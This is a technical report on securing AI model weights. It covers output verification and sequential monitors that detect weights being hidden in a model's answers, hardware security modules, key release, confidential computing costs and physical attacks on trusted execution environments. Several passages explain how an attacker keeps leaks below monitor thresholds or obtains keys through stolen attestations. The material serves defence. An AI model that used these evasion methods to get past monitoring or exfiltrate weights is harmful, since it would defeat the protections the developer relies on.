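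Verification is harder when the verifier and the server use different equipment. Karvonen and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights, on two generations of Nvidia accelerators and treated the results from both as honest. Their standard score then failed to reliably detect a small change in the model's randomness setting. It detected the change reliably when the verifier used the same type of chip and the same software as the server.

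A company could also try to remove the rounding differences. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites evidence that many fast inference systems already give bit-for-bit identical results if the hardware, the low-level software and the number of requests processed together stay the same. If the server logged all these conditions, the verifier could recreate them and require an exact match. This approach is harder for a company that serves one model on several types of chip.

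### How much room the thief keeps

Rinberg and colleagues estimated how much data a thief could still get past the check. They gave 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations to each of four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, and limited each response to 500 tokens.

Their rule sorts tokens into three classes. A token is "safe" if rounding could plausibly have made it win with the given seed. Otherwise it is "suspicious" if the model ranked it near the top before the random draw, and "dangerous" if the model ranked it lower. The ranking makes up for errors in the first test, which gave the worst possible score to about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens on the 30-billion-weight model.

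The researchers counted how many tokens the verifier would accept at each position, rather than testing particular attacks. If it would accept k tokens, no method of hiding data can convey more than log₂ k bits at that position, which is zero bits when k is 1 and one bit when k is 2. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this upper limit was below 0.5% of what the thief could send by choosing freely from the whole vocabulary. A free choice carries about 16 bits, so 0.5% is roughly 0.08 bits per token.

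That slows a theft by a factor of at least 200. With about 1,000 GB of outgoing text a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one. Rinberg and colleagues write the traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, an eighth as much. They appear to mean gigabytes, because the one-day figure is correct only in that unit and another of their calculations assumes 1 TB of text a day.

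The false-alarm rate is less clear. In the abstract, Rinberg and colleagues put it below 10⁻², or one honest token in a hundred. In their list of contributions, they give 10⁻² per cent, or one in ten thousand. They don't repeat the number when they discuss the results, but a plot comparing the four models shows the rate in per cent, so the smaller figure is probably right. At that rate, about one honest 500-token answer in twenty would still contain a false alarm.

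The factor of 200 also somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because it assumes a baseline in which a thief can send complete gibberish, which a perplexity filter would already catch. The compression experiments in the previous section suggest that ordinary answers contain about 1.4 bits per token. Compared with a perfect filter for natural-looking text, verification therefore reduces the amount of data a thief can hide by a factor of 15 to 20.

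However, the ceiling assumes an unusually well-informed thief, whose outside accomplice knows the seed and the model's exact probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues also analysed a case in which the accomplice never learns the seed and the server has limited time to search for convenient answers. If 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, the ceiling falls to just over 0.02 bits per token. They call this a much simplified model, because a thief might find prompts that produce more near-ties than usual. Nobody yet knows how many more, and the number affects the main result too.

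Neither group tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model proposes several tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any proposal that is likely enough, and Rinberg and colleagues say this could let a thief hide more data.

### Adding up weak evidence

A patient thief can keep each answer within the range of normal variation. The deviations may still form a pattern over many answers, but a monitor that keeps testing for one will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a method that adds up the evidence across answers and limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

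They first measure how often an honest answer contains a mismatch at a position where the winning token led by more than a certain margin. The monitor then starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

1 + λ(A − q)

- A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it does not.
- q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one.
- λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. The monitor chooses it from earlier answers only.

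With q = 0.2 and λ = 2, an answer with a wide-margin mismatch multiplies the score by 2.6, and one without multiplies it by 0.6. If 20% of honest answers contain such a mismatch, the average factor is 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If a thief raises the rate to 50%, the score typically reaches 200 after about 24 answers.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the alarm to go off at a score of 200. Ville's inequality guarantees that an honest stream has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching that level. They allow another 0.5% for the possibility that they underestimated q, so the total false-alarm probability is at most 1%. In practice, they run seven monitors with different margins and average the scores.

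The researchers tested the method on four open models against two attackers. The weaker one controls the model server but cannot see the random numbers generated from the seed, so it doesn't know which token the model should output. The stronger one knows the seed and can limit its deviations to near-ties between tokens, where honest mismatches are common. They tested the stronger attacker at rates of about 0.007 to 0.010, 0.017 to 0.026, and 0.030 to 0.047 bits per token.

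| Model | Honest answers with at least one mismatch | Weaker attacker: median answers before the alarm | Stronger attacker: streams caught at the low, middle and high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The monitor caught every stream from the weaker attacker and raised no false alarms on honest streams. How well it detected the stronger attacker depended on the model. OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only some of their weights. Both had more honest mismatches at wide margins, which made the attacker harder to detect. These mismatches may occur because a rounding error changes which weights the model uses, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that four models are too few to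 establish the cause.

The tests were small. For each model, the researchers drew 1,000 streams of 250 answers from the same pool of 250, so the results show how the monitor handles different orders and mixes of those answers, but not how it would do on another service. They also estimated q from only 125 honest answers, which requires a wide safety margin. If 75% of those answers contain a mismatch, q has to be set at roughly 86%. A company with millions of honest answers could set q much closer to the true rate and might catch slower thefts, though nobody has tested this.

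Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the three-class rule from the 2025 paper, raising an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. This alarm never detected the weaker attacker, but it went off on 98 to 100% of honest streams. These results reflect the choice of alarm more than the token scores, and Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine those scores. An honest stream of 250 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B contains about 70,000 tokens, so even an error rate of one in ten thousand tokens would produce about seven false alarms.

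### Combining verification with an upload limit

Verification limits the share of the traffic that a thief can use, so the time he needs still depends on the total. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a worst case, in which 200,000 accelerators each write 2,000 tokens a second and leave the thief 0.1 bits per token:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 4 × 10⁷ bits per second ≈ 430 GB per day

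At that rate, extracting a 1 TB model would take under three days despite verification. The calculation assumes about 70 times as much traffic as the 200-day estimate does, a cluster running at full capacity and a thief who controls every answer.

If the upload limit is 1 TB a day and verification leaves a thief 0.5% of that for hidden data, he can smuggle out 5 GB a day. If he compresses a 1 TB model sixteenfold, he could steal it in about 12 days, so the two defences together still need someone to respond to alarms. With a limit of 100 GB a day, the same theft would take about 125 days.

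The gains from compressing honest answers and the gains from verification do not simply multiply. Compression allows a lower cap, but a thief who has to pass verification is already limited to a small amount of hidden data per token, and he can still send as many tokens as before. The lower cap helps when verification fails, for example if the thief finds a route that bypasses the log. It also helps against a very fast theft, which could be over before the verification server has checked any answers. A company could prevent such a theft by holding each answer until it passes verification, but customers would wait longer.

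Companies also have a commercial reason to install verification, since it finds ordinary faults too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes made the model insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. In their tests, 300 tokens were enough to detect a model with weights compressed to 4 bits each. If a company logs its seeds, it can also check any past request, according to the 2026 conference version of *DiFR*.

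Keri Warr of Anthropic co-authored the 2025 papers on verification and the 2026 paper on adding up evidence. Rinberg and colleagues thank Jacob Lagerros for insights from "implementing the proposed scheme in real-world settings", but do not name a company that uses the scheme.

### What the defender has to trust

Verification moves much of the problem from the model server to a smaller set of systems. The verification server also needs a copy of the weights, so it is a target too. It is easier to protect because it can work slowly and only has to send out its verdicts, so its upload limit can be far lower than a chatbot's. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using separate hardware, run by a separate team and perhaps disconnected from the network most of the time. This separation may conflict with the need for matching equipment, since software that closely resembles the model server's may share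 its vulnerabilities.

The log has to record what customers received, because the check will miss a thief who sends one answer and logs another. The thief must also be unable to predict which answers the verification server will pick, or to influence the seed. If he can try many seeds and keep the one he likes, he can steer an answer without causing a mismatch.

The method by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also requires a period when the company knows the server has not been compromised. If a thief already controls the server then, the monitor will treat his interference as normal. Changes in the server's software or in the kinds of questions customers ask can invalidate the measurements from this period, so the company has to repeat them.

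A cryptographic proof that the server ran the model correctly would remove the need to trust a verification server. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds to produce such a proof for one token from a model with 7 billion weights, which is far too slow for a commercial service.

Like an upload cap, verification does not protect small secrets. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor missed the stronger attacker leaking 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or 30 answers of average length. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a thief who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key.

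## Hardware modules that guard keys

AI developers can encrypt the weights they store, so that a thief who copies the file also needs the key. Upload limits can't protect the key itself, because it is typically only 32 bytes long. Developers can instead keep it in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without releasing them.

A hardware security module (HSM) is usually a card inside a server or a box in a rack. Other computers send it small jobs, such as signing a message or decrypting a few bytes, and it returns the results. Banks use HSMs to check the PINs of bank cards. An intruder who takes over a connected server can send jobs to the HSM until the defenders lock him out, but he can't copy the key to use afterward.

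### Certification under FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for devices and programs that handle cryptographic keys. Accredited laboratories test a product against it, and a joint American and Canadian programme issues the certificate. The standard has four levels.

| Level | Physical protection | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts; software alone can qualify | No login required |
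| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering | Login by role, such as "operator" |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, with circuits that erase the keys if someone opens it | Login by individual; keys enter and leave only in encrypted form or in separate pieces |
| 4 | Sensors that detect penetration from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | Login with more than one proof of identity |

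A certificate covers particular versions of the hardware and firmware, but not the customer's rules about who may use the keys. Even a Level 4 device will therefore decrypt a file for a thief who has a valid login.

### How developers lock the weights

RAND lists hardware-based encryption of stored weights among its controls for protecting them. Sending terabytes through an HSM would take far too long, so developers generally use two keys, a method called envelope encryption. An ordinary server encrypts the weights with a data key. The HSM then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a master key that never leaves the device:

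encrypted weights = Encrypt(weights, data key)

wrapped key = Encrypt(data key, master key)

The developer can store the wrapped key next to the encrypted weights, because the wrapped key is useless without the HSM. For a 2 TB model, the HSM has to process only the 32-byte data key.

Encryption methods can safely process only a limited amount of data. Model weights are large, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) warns that they are more likely than most files to exceed these limits. AES-GCM, a very common method, can encrypt at most about 69 GB as one message, so a 2 TB model has to be split into at least 30 pieces.

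### One key release from start to finish

Pattern Labs, an AI security company, wrote the paper with Anthropic as a guide to running models on computers that the model's owner does not fully trust. Its design uses a key management service, which applies the access rules and can keep its master key in an HSM. With human approval added, a release works like this:

1. A server starts an isolated program that will run the model. The program creates a new pair of keys: a public key that anyone may see and a private key that stays in its protected memory.
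2. The program fetches the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key, and opens an encrypted connection to the key service.
3. It sends the service the wrapped key and an attestation that includes the new public key.
4. The key service checks the attestation and refuses the request unless both the hardware and the software are on its approved list.
5. If the rules require human approval, the service waits until enough people have given it.
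6. The HSM unwraps the data key and encrypts it again with the program's public key.
7. The program opens the result with its private key, decrypts the weights and loads the model. The key service logs the release.

The new key pair also prevents replay attacks. If a thief sends an old attestation, the service encrypts the data key with an old public key, and the thief can't decrypt it because the matching private key disappeared when the earlier program shut down.

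| Measure | Whom it stops | Who may still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the stored weights | A thief with a stolen disk or backup | A thief who keeps the file until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption |
| Keeping the master key in an HSM | An administrator who wants to copy it | An administrator who is allowed to use it |
| Checking the attestation | Someone who has altered the software or uses an unapproved machine | Someone who finds a flaw in approved software |
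| Requiring several approvals | One rogue or deceived administrator | Several who work together |
| Encrypting the data key for one program | An eavesdropper, or an intruder on the server outside the isolated program | An intruder inside the isolated program |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all advertise cloud services that release keys only to attested machines. Amazon also claims that its own staff cannot access customers' data on its Nitro servers. Outsiders usually find such claims hard to check, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a third party has verified Amazon's claim about Nitro.

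### Approval by several people

A company can require several approvals by having the key service count them in software or by splitting the key itself. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) mentions that organisations at the root of the web's certificate system can split their keys with Shamir's secret sharing and keep them in guarded HSMs with no internet connection.

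Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The company picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. One point isn't enough, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key. To require three people, the company uses a parabola instead of a line.

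The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues accepts either method. It emphasises two-person approval for operations on the most sensitive weights and the keys that protect them. For any operation on the weights, at least one of the two people must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Thiergart and colleagues consider this especially important because private companies cannot vet employees as deeply as a government can.

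A large service starts and restarts servers constantly, so requiring two people to approve every key release would be slow, and they would soon approve requests without reading them. Letting the key service handle routine releases, and requiring two people to approve any change to its rules, is more practical. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights.

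### How a thief could get the key released

A thief who can change the rules for using a key does not need to break into the HSM that holds it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a developer who keeps both the encrypted weights and the key service in an Amazon cloud account. Someone who takes over the account's administrator login can find the weights, make a simple edit that gives him permission to decrypt them, and then use the key service to do so. The cloud company could also bypass the rules, since it runs the machines that enforce them.

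The developer can instead run a key service on its own machines, which prevents such an edit through the cloud account. The developer then has to make the service secure, connect it safely over an outside network and check attestations correctly, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that these are hard engineering tasks. If the service doesn't properly check the signature on an attestation, a thief can substitute their own software and still receive the key.

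A third option is to run the key service inside the isolated environment, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively make this necessary, so a separate HSM in a rack is not enough at those levels. But some isolated environments have no permanent storage, so the key would be lost when they shut down. The developer would have to keep one running all the time, which adds complications.

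The developer also has to keep the list of approved software up to date. If the developer retires a program because of a security flaw but leaves it on the list, a thief can start the old version, receive the key and exploit the flaw. A thief could also tamper with the computers that build the software, so that the approved version contains malicious code. One defence against this is a reproducible build, in which several parties independently compile the same source code and check that they get identical programs.

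### Where the protection ends

A hardware security module (HSM) can sign data without the key ever leaving the module, but it has far too little memory and speed to run a large model, so model weights have to be used outside it. OpenAI contrasts weights with cryptocurrency "cold wallets", which their owners can keep offline. Weights are useful mainly while they are online, and the company has to decrypt them to use them.

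In theory, homomorphic encryption would let a computer run the model without decrypting anything, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, it is not yet practical at the scale and speed AI models need.

While a chatbot is running, its decrypted weights stay in the accelerators' memory. A thief who controls that memory can copy the weights without needing the key. Encrypting stored weights still helps a great deal because it protects backups, discarded drives and files in transit, leaving fewer places from which a thief can steal them. The machines that run the model need other protection, such as the upload limits described earlier or isolated execution.

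OpenAI's 2024 post proposed decrypting model weights only inside the accelerator, and only on particular chips or groups of chips. A thief who took over the host server or the storage system would then get only encrypted data. OpenAI called the technology "still nascent" and expected it to have flaws, as earlier versions for ordinary processors had.

### Security modules inside AI chips

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a security module for every high-performance AI chip sold to data centres. This module, which is different from an HSM in a rack, would check that the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from working, so owners would have to install security updates.

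A company buys a hardware security module to protect its own keys, whereas the module proposed by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) might have to withstand attacks by the chip's owner. CNAS found that current AI chips already had some of the necessary parts, and it expected tamper protection to be the main technical challenge.

Current chips have roots of trust. CNAS notes that Google uses on-chip security features to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. AI chips have less complete protection than the SL5 draft requires. Thiergart and colleagues report that on Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected part of the server's main processor. They want the accelerator to control these functions itself.

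Most manufacturers keep the designs of their roots of trust secret, so customers have to take their quality on trust. Two projects publish theirs:

- **OpenTitan** is a complete security chip that Google and the British non-profit lowRISC launched in 2019. It has its own processor, key storage and sensors that detect tampering. Manufacturers can produce it as a separate chip or build a version into a larger one.
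- **Caliptra** is a smaller block that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced in 2022 for use inside data-centre processors and accelerators. It gives the chip an identity, measures the firmware at start-up and signs attestations.

An open design lets outside experts look for mistakes and several manufacturers share the cost of fixing them. But a published design does not prove that a factory followed it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacture could install a back door that bypasses every other protection. The manufacturer also decides which firmware to sign, even when the design is open.

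### What the SL5 draft asks of keys and hardware

The draft's hardware requirements mostly concern the accelerators in a weight enclave. Each accelerator must store keys in a separate secure area that its host server cannot read, and must have an identity key built in by the manufacturer. It must accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer and check a signature on all other code before running it. Accelerators must also verify each other's identity before exchanging data. If a sensor detects tampering, the chip might erase its sensitive data.

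Chipmakers have to include these features before they finalise a design, so Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to negotiate with the chipmakers years ahead. Buyers would also test a sample of the finished chips, for example by checking that they reject unsigned firmware. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

The draft specifies a FIPS 140-3 level only for the encryptors on network links between buildings, which need at least Level 3. Each link needs two encryptors in series from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether Level 3 is enough against the most capable states. The US National Security Agency certifies stronger devices, but only the government and its contractors can get them.

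### What developers say they use

OpenAI said in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) that it kept passwords and other secrets in key management services. Employees needed approval from several people to access storage containing model weights, and the access expired unless they renewed it. OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest narrower permissions than employees might otherwise request, and people reviewed the suggestions. OpenAI did not say in the post whether an HSM guards a key to the weights.

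Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls with its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including a requirement that two people approve access to model weights. Anthropic expects encryption to be one of the protections under its ASL-3 security standard. Companies that host its models must have equivalent controls, such as approval before deploying a model and logs that auditors can check. Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs, published in June 2025, is a reference design and does not describe Anthropic's own systems.

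In the October 2026 update of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic added goals for physical and platform security because it is building its own data centres and running more of its software directly on the hardware. The public version omits details that could help attackers. Anthropic also reported that a prototype of inference verification runs on its commercial service. While building the prototype, it began signing all tokens sent between its internal systems, and the signatures have so far revealed one harmless fault.

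## Running a model inside encrypted, isolated hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) gives a model's weights some protection while the model is running. It is a part of a processor that isolates and encrypts code and data in use, so even the machine's operator cannot read them. Engineers call this confidential computing.

Intel and AMD sell TEEs in their server processors. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Intel's older SGX protects a single program. Nvidia extended the idea to accelerators with the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) from its Hopper generation.

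### Protecting the user, the model or both

In a cloud-based AI service, the user, the developer who owns the model and the company that owns the servers may not trust one another. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two aims of running a model in encrypted, isolated hardware. One is to protect the user's data, so that only the user and the model can read the questions and answers. The other is to protect the model, so that a developer can run it in another company's data centre, or on a customer's premises, without handing over the weights. For the most dangerous models, the developer might also want to keep the weights from its own staff, starting in training.

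A TEE can protect the model's weights from the cloud company without protecting the user's question. This happens if the company decrypts each question before passing it to the TEE. To prevent this, the user's device has to encrypt the question so that only the TEE can read it. The user also needs some assurance that the program in the TEE doesn't keep a copy. Attestation identifies the program, but someone still has to read its source code to check what it does.

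The TEE also has to include the accelerator. In the first of two designs that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the accelerator has its own TEE and exchanges only encrypted data with the rest of the server. In the strictest version, only the accelerator has the decryption key, so the main processor (CPU) forwards data it cannot read. Nvidia's version needs a second TEE on the CPU, where a program handles the data in readable form before encrypting it for the GPU.

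The second design connects the CPU's TEE to an accelerator that has no TEE of its own. The server gives the CPU's TEE exclusive control of the accelerator, but data travels between them unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this design is "not airtight" and needs further protections on the accelerator.

### One question, from the user to the GPU and back

Suppose a doctor asks a model about a patient's test results, and the model runs on a single Nvidia GPU in a cloud company's server. The key service has already checked the server and released the key to the weights, and the GPU has loaded them. The question then takes this route:

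1. The doctor's software checks an attestation from the protected virtual machine and encrypts the question with the public key it contains. Only the doctor's own computer can read the question so far.
2. The cloud company's network forwards the message. Its administrators can see when the message arrived and how long it is, but not what it says.
3. The virtual machine decrypts the question. Its own operating system and programs can now read it. The server's operating system, its administrators and other customers cannot, because the CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys they never receive.
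4. The virtual machine encrypts the question again for the GPU, using a key that only the two of them share. The question passes through ordinary memory and over the PCIe link, which connects the CPU to the GPU. The server's operating system can copy it there, but only in encrypted form.
5. The GPU decrypts the question inside its package and runs the model. Programs on the GPU can read both the question and the weights. The GPU switches off the debugging tools that could otherwise reveal them.
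6. The GPU encrypts each token of the answer and returns it to the virtual machine, which decrypts it and encrypts it again for the doctor.

The data is therefore readable in the virtual machine and on the GPU, and a software flaw in either place could expose it. With TDX, the doctor and the developer have to trust an entire operating system. SGX requires them to trust less software but is considerably harder to use, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025). Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing everything the model doesn't need from the protected software.

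### From Hopper to Blackwell

The H100 protects data on its way from the CPU but does not encrypt its own memory. This memory sits in the same package as the processor, so a thief would have to get inside the package to read it directly. The H100 also sends data to other GPUs unencrypted over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between them. To stay protected, the data has to go through the CPU instead.

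This detour seriously limits large models because their GPUs exchange data at every step. Chrapek and colleagues cite a rate of 3 gigabytes per second between H100 machines in confidential mode, compared with 40 without it. A single H100 with 80 GB of memory can hold at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each, so confidential computing on Hopper was practical mainly for small models.

Blackwell chips encrypt NVLink traffic. Chrapek and colleagues say the chips also encrypt GPU memory, but the team could not test one because no cloud company then offered Blackwell in confidential mode.

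Control SC-8(1) of the draft SL5 standard requires the accelerators in a weight enclave to encrypt all data they send to one another, in hardware, and to detect any changes made in transit. Blackwell's NVLink encryption appears to meet this requirement. The control also requires data to stay encrypted from its origin until it reaches the accelerator, which must block the host server from its memory before decrypting anything and encrypt the results before restoring the host's access. Blackwell does not meet this second requirement because it relies on a TEE in the CPU.

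Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require trusting the CPU. They also warn that encryption cannot stop an attacker who might combine several approved operations on the accelerator, each harmless alone, to leak data. Ascend-CC counters this by attesting the sequence of tasks as well as the code. A developer could also bundle operations into larger units and verify that no combination of these units leaks data. This would not require the chipmaker's help but would make the software more complicated.

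### What confidential mode costs

Four studies compared the same work with confidential mode on and off. Chrapek and colleagues rented an H100 from Microsoft's cloud. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used an H100 rented from Google's cloud. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 as it switched repeatedly between three models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used a server with eight Blackwell B200s and Intel TDX.

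| Study | Chips and models | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100; 7 billion weights | 4 to 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100; 7 billion and 30 billion weights | 15% and 17% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100; three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, swapped in and out | 31 to 41% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 with standard software; 8 billion weights | 34 to 39% |
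| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 with adapted software; 72 billion weights | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s with adapted software; 229 billion weights | 1.5% with four, about 3% with eight |

Two of these studies divide the difference in speed by the slower speed instead of the normal one. Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1% on this basis. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues report that throughput was 45 to 70% higher without confidential mode, which equals a loss of 31 to 41% with it.

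Wang and colleagues also found that users waited 22 to 28% longer for the first token. But the test sent ten requests per second to a server that could answer only about 1.5, so waits for the smaller model were around five minutes. The increase therefore mostly reflects a longer queue, not the delay that encryption adds to one request. More usefully, they found that the larger model reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and about 40 without it. They suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a first estimate. They ran the tests with Secure Boot switched off, so they don't claim that their set-up was fully secure.

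The 1 to 3% figures need some caution. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor, and they measured speed without testing whether the protection holds. They cite a similar result from Nvidia, which also has a commercial interest. Their method is careful, though. They changed only the confidential mode between paired runs on the same server, and repeated the most important tests five times in each mode.

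### A cost per command and a cost per byte

Asad and Grunseid trace the slowdown to two sources. The first is a fixed cost for each operation between the CPU and the GPU. The CPU tells the GPU what to calculate by sending it commands, and in confidential mode these travel through an encrypted channel. Sending one took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, or about 12 more:

extra time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds

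In one test, the model wrote eight answers at once. Each step generated one token for every answer and needed about 185 commands, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51. Throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 tokens per second to 1,179. The added time per step stays the same when the server handles more conversations at once, so it is spread over more tokens.

Software can remove most of this slowdown by recording a series of commands and sending it as one. In a simplified test without a real model, a step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode when the CPU sent the commands separately, but only 4% longer when it sent them together.

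Confidential mode also makes the GPU wait while the CPU copies each new token. Normally, the GPU would start the next step during the copying. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate process, which removed most of the 34 to 39% loss. The common programs for running models did not yet include this change by default, so a company that only switches on confidential mode may see the full loss.

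The second source of delay is encrypting data sent between GPUs, which adds time for each byte. Encryption reduced the speed of these transfers by 10 to 18%, and very small transfers took about four times as long. The effect on the whole service depends on how much time the GPUs spend exchanging data. If the exchange takes up a fifth of each step and encryption makes it 10% longer, the step takes 2% longer. Handling more conversations at once does not reduce this slowdown, because the GPUs then have more data to exchange.

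Reading a question requires more of this exchange than writing the answer. With eight GPUs, the loss fell from 14% for 256-token answers to about 1% for 2,048-token answers. The loss also depends on how the company divides the model among the chips. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss while keeping 94% of the speed.

Training requires the GPUs to pool their results constantly, so it slows down more. Asad and Grunseid found that training steps took 11 to 13% longer, or 24% longer with 8-bit numbers. They think this slowdown comes from the hardware and that better software can't remove it.

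Loading a model is also slow, because every weight must pass through the encrypted link. In one test, the link's speed fell from 51.6 GB per second to 3.5, though another test measured about 10. At 3.5 GB per second, filling the 183 GB of usable memory on a B200 takes 52 seconds instead of less than four. This explains the poor results of Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, whose GPU kept loading different models. A service that keeps one model in memory has this delay only at start-up.

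None of these studies measured a model spread over several servers. A 2 TB model needs at least eleven B200s, but the test server had eight. Confidential mode blocks the usual direct transfers between GPUs in different servers, so the data has to go through the CPUs of both servers. A new standard called TDISP is meant to allow direct, encrypted transfers, but the hardware and software Asad and Grunseid used did not yet support it.

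A company could run a small model on CPUs alone. Chrapek and colleagues ran models of up to 70 billion weights on Intel CPUs that encrypt their memory and the links between processors. Confidential GPUs were faster, but for small jobs they cost up to twice as much per token.

### Attacks by someone who can open the server

In 2025, three attacks showed that cheap equipment can defeat the TEEs in Intel and AMD processors. All three need physical access to the server, because someone has to install a device between the processor and its memory.

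| Attack | Cost of the device | TEEs affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Secret attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Encryption keys and secret attestation keys |

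Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and then extended it to newer servers in *TEE.fail*. According to The Hacker News (2025), the team extracted some attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. A thief with the budget RAND assigns to an amateur could afford the equipment, but would still need technical skill and access to the server.

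TEE.fail also affects Nvidia's GPUs, even though the researchers did not break into the GPU itself. Nvidia's protection relies on the CPU's TEE, and with stolen attestation keys the researchers could run AI programs on a GPU without TEE protection while making it appear protected. A key service that relies on the attestation could then release the decryption key for model weights to a machine a thief controls. The developer can reduce this risk by accepting only specific machines it knows are in a guarded building.

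Intel and AMD consider these physical attacks out of scope for their products. Intel (2025) took this position on TEE.fail, as it had on WireTap and Battering RAM, while confirming that TEE.fail applies to several generations of its Xeon server processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any fix. After Battering RAM, Intel also urged customers to protect their machines physically and pointed to a feature of some Xeon processors that can provide additional protection, SecurityWeek reported.

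The vendors' position is consistent, since both had already excluded physical attacks, but customers may not know about the exclusion. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, notes that cloud services, finance companies and defence contractors rely widely on these technologies. A customer who buys protection against the cloud company itself might reasonably expect it to cover the company's data centre staff.

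A quick fix is unlikely because software and firmware updates can't repair the flaw, as *Battering RAM* confirms. *TEE Anchor* (2026) attributes both the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks to the way current processors encrypt memory, so chipmakers would have to change the processor itself. An earlier Intel technology for consumer computers resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

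The GPU may also have physical weaknesses. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, warns that someone with direct access to unencrypted GPU memory could read its contents, perhaps even after a restart. It was discussing research prototypes without hardware support from the chipmaker. The H100 has that support, but its memory is also unencrypted, so the concern is relevant to it, though getting inside the package would be much harder than fitting a device beside a CPU.

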